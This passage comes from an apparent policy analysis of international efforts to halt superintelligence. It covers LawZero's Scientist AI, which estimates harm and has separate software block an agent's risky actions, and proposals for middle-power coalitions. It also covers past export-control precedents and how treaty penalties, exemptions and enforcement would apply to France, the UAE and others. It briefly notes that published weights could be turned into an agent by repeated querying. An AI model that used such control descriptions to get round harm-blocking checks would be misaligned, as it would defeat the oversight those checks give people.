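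2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
3. If the estimate exceeds a limit that people have chosen, separate software blocks the action.

LawZero signed the Paris declaration in November as a civil-society group. If its method works, Canada could offer other countries its own alternative to forbidden agents. But LawZero started with less than a hundredth of the money Mistral raised in September, and it has not yet shown that such a system can match agents at useful work. Publishing the weights would also be risky, because someone could turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best serve a goal and having a program carry out the answer.

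### Proposals for middle powers to act first

Other countries could start without the United States if it won't lead. In 2025 researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed a coalition that would try to stop every country, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The agreement would include a public list of red lines, each with a fixed penalty. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target couldn't easily retaliate against one of them.

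The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By 2025 figures, the 20 countries whose leaders first signed the September call have about 15% of output but only 6% of the population. Adding the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would easily meet the output condition but raise the population share to only about 15%. The coalition would then need India, or at least two of Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. India and the EU could meet both conditions by themselves.

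The population condition makes the coalition look less like a club of rich countries, but it also gives a few very large states something close to a veto over whether it starts. The plan's success may therefore depend on India, which has signed neither of the 2026 texts.

Washington could also pressure members one at a time, for example by threatening Canada with tariffs or offering Korea more chips. A country that depends on American troops might give way before the coalition could help. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage members from giving way, but they would also discourage countries from joining. The coalition would have some leverage, because American chip companies rely on Dutch machines and Korean memory. It would have to use that leverage early, because a superpower that believed it was a year from superintelligence might put up with a complete embargo.

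Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and recommends that middle powers help the United States beat China and, since Washington needs them, bargain for a share of the benefits. Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A promised share would be worthless if nobody could, but might be worth a great deal if the United States could. Even then, the June order shows how quickly Washington can withdraw access. A government unsure whether control is possible might support controls in public while bargaining for access in private, and the UAE is already doing both.

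### What allies did about earlier controls

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important machines. Both countries joined, but Japan's rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch rules that September, nearly eleven months after the American ones.

Each government also wrote its own terms. Japan listed 23 types of equipment and didn't name China as the target. The Dutch, who already blocked exports of ASML's newest machines, extended their controls only to the more advanced models of the older generation. Chinese customers bought the machines they still could, and their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

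The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines suggest that close allies can accept a costly American control, but late and in a narrower form. The delay was tolerable for machines because each month of control still prevented some deliveries, whereas a model published during an eleven-month delay would stay available afterwards. The Dutch and Japanese governments were also restricting sales to a rival of the United States, which is easier to defend at home than stopping a domestic AI project.

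India is a better precedent for outright refusal. It never signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from building them. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries restricted nuclear exports, but India tested again in 1998. In 2008, more than thirty years after the first test, the suppliers gave India an exemption for civilian nuclear trade, even though it had kept its weapons.

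MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its treaty to a military alliance of former rivals against a common threat, and criticises the analogy with non-proliferation. The distinction is fair as far as the treaty's terms go, because MIRI's limit would apply to every member, including the United States and China. An Indian negotiator could still point out that those two countries would own the best existing models when everyone stopped.

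### How the rules would treat France and the UAE

The proposals put pressure on outsiders in several ways, and most of them work better on the UAE than on France.

Denying chips to non-members is central to MIRI's plan. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or run the relevant AI chips. Cutting off supply would stop the UAE's growth almost at once, while France could keep using the chips it already has.

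Aguirre asks every country to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Such **market exclusion** would hurt Mistral, which earns money from companies abroad, but would barely affect IFM, which gives its models away. Germany would also have trouble excluding Mistral if it joined the regime and France didn't, because EU law lets a company in one member state sell its services in the others, with limited exceptions for matters such as public security. Before counting Germany as a member, an assessor should therefore check whether France is likely to join too.

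Wider trade sanctions meet the same obstacle. The EU sets trade policy for all its members, so a tariff on French goods would start a dispute with the whole bloc, which adopted a law in 2023 that lets it retaliate against economic coercion. The UAE has no such bloc to support it. Its economy relies on trade and finance, and its currency is tied to the dollar, so American financial sanctions would do serious damage. They would also hurt American companies building data centres there.

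**Shared access to safe tools** is the main reward. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes pooling countries' resources in an international laboratory, which could supply tools to its members. The UAE has already accepted American security conditions in return for chips, so it might well accept similar conditions for tools. France would value the offer less because it has Mistral, and after June 2026 it would probably insist on holding its own copies of the tools. The other members could safely allow that only for narrow systems.

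MIRI's treaty would also allow cyber or military operations against a dangerous project. France has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so a military threat against it isn't credible, and a cyberattack on a French data centre would badly damage the alliance. Washington could threaten to withdraw American forces from the air base they use near Abu Dhabi, but it would lose the base if it did so.

Washington would therefore have to persuade France, rather than force it, by offering something France wants, such as equal limits on American companies and a share in running the inspections.

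### Refusal, exemption and weak enforcement

Joining a regime doesn't guarantee that a government will stop a release.

| Outcome | What the government does | Effect on open weights | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Doesn't sign | Release stays legal, but members can cut off chips | Whether the developer already has enough chips |
| Joining with an exemption | Signs, but excludes open or national models | Release stays legal, and chips keep arriving | The clauses on scope and national security |
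| Joining without enforcing | Signs the full rules but doesn't police them | Release is illegal but may go unpunished | Inspectors, budget, penalties and cases |

Letting a country join with an exemption could be worse for the regime than having it stay out. Members can deny chips to a country that stays out, but they would normally keep supplying one that joined. If France joined with an exemption for open models, American companies could sell Mistral the chips for a model that no American company could lawfully build.

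France is also the most likely of the nine to ask for an exemption, since it won similar ones in the EU AI Act. South Korea has less reason to defend openness, because it may keep its frontier model closed. It would be more likely to ask for a national exemption covering only that project. Other members could accept this more safely if South Korea agreed never to publish the weights.

If the United States and China jointly backed a regime, Britain, Canada and Japan would probably join without a broad exemption. None of the three has an open-weight developer close to the frontier, and all depend heavily on the United States. Japan would become harder to predict if its trillion-weight project succeeded. India would probably refuse at first or demand special terms. Brazil would prefer a process under the United Nations, as it and the other BRICS countries said in July 2025. The UN gathered all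 193 members in Geneva a year later to discuss AI governance, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart. These guesses rest on a short record, and a serious AI accident could change any of them.

If Washington stayed outside, most of the nine would probably go no further than declarations and shared testing, with Canada the most likely exception. A middle-power coalition without France would leave Mistral free to publish, and one without the United States would also leave much larger developers free to do so.

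Weak enforcement is hardest to predict because it becomes visible only after a government has joined. The UAE is a particular worry because its government would both fund the two laboratories and inspect them. It could easily stop a release, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so. Foreign inspectors with access to the data centres would reduce that problem.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, shows why an ordinary law's threshold, fines and enforcement all matter. It requires safety measures for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which no Korean model has reached. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a company that has spent millions of dollars on a training run. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.
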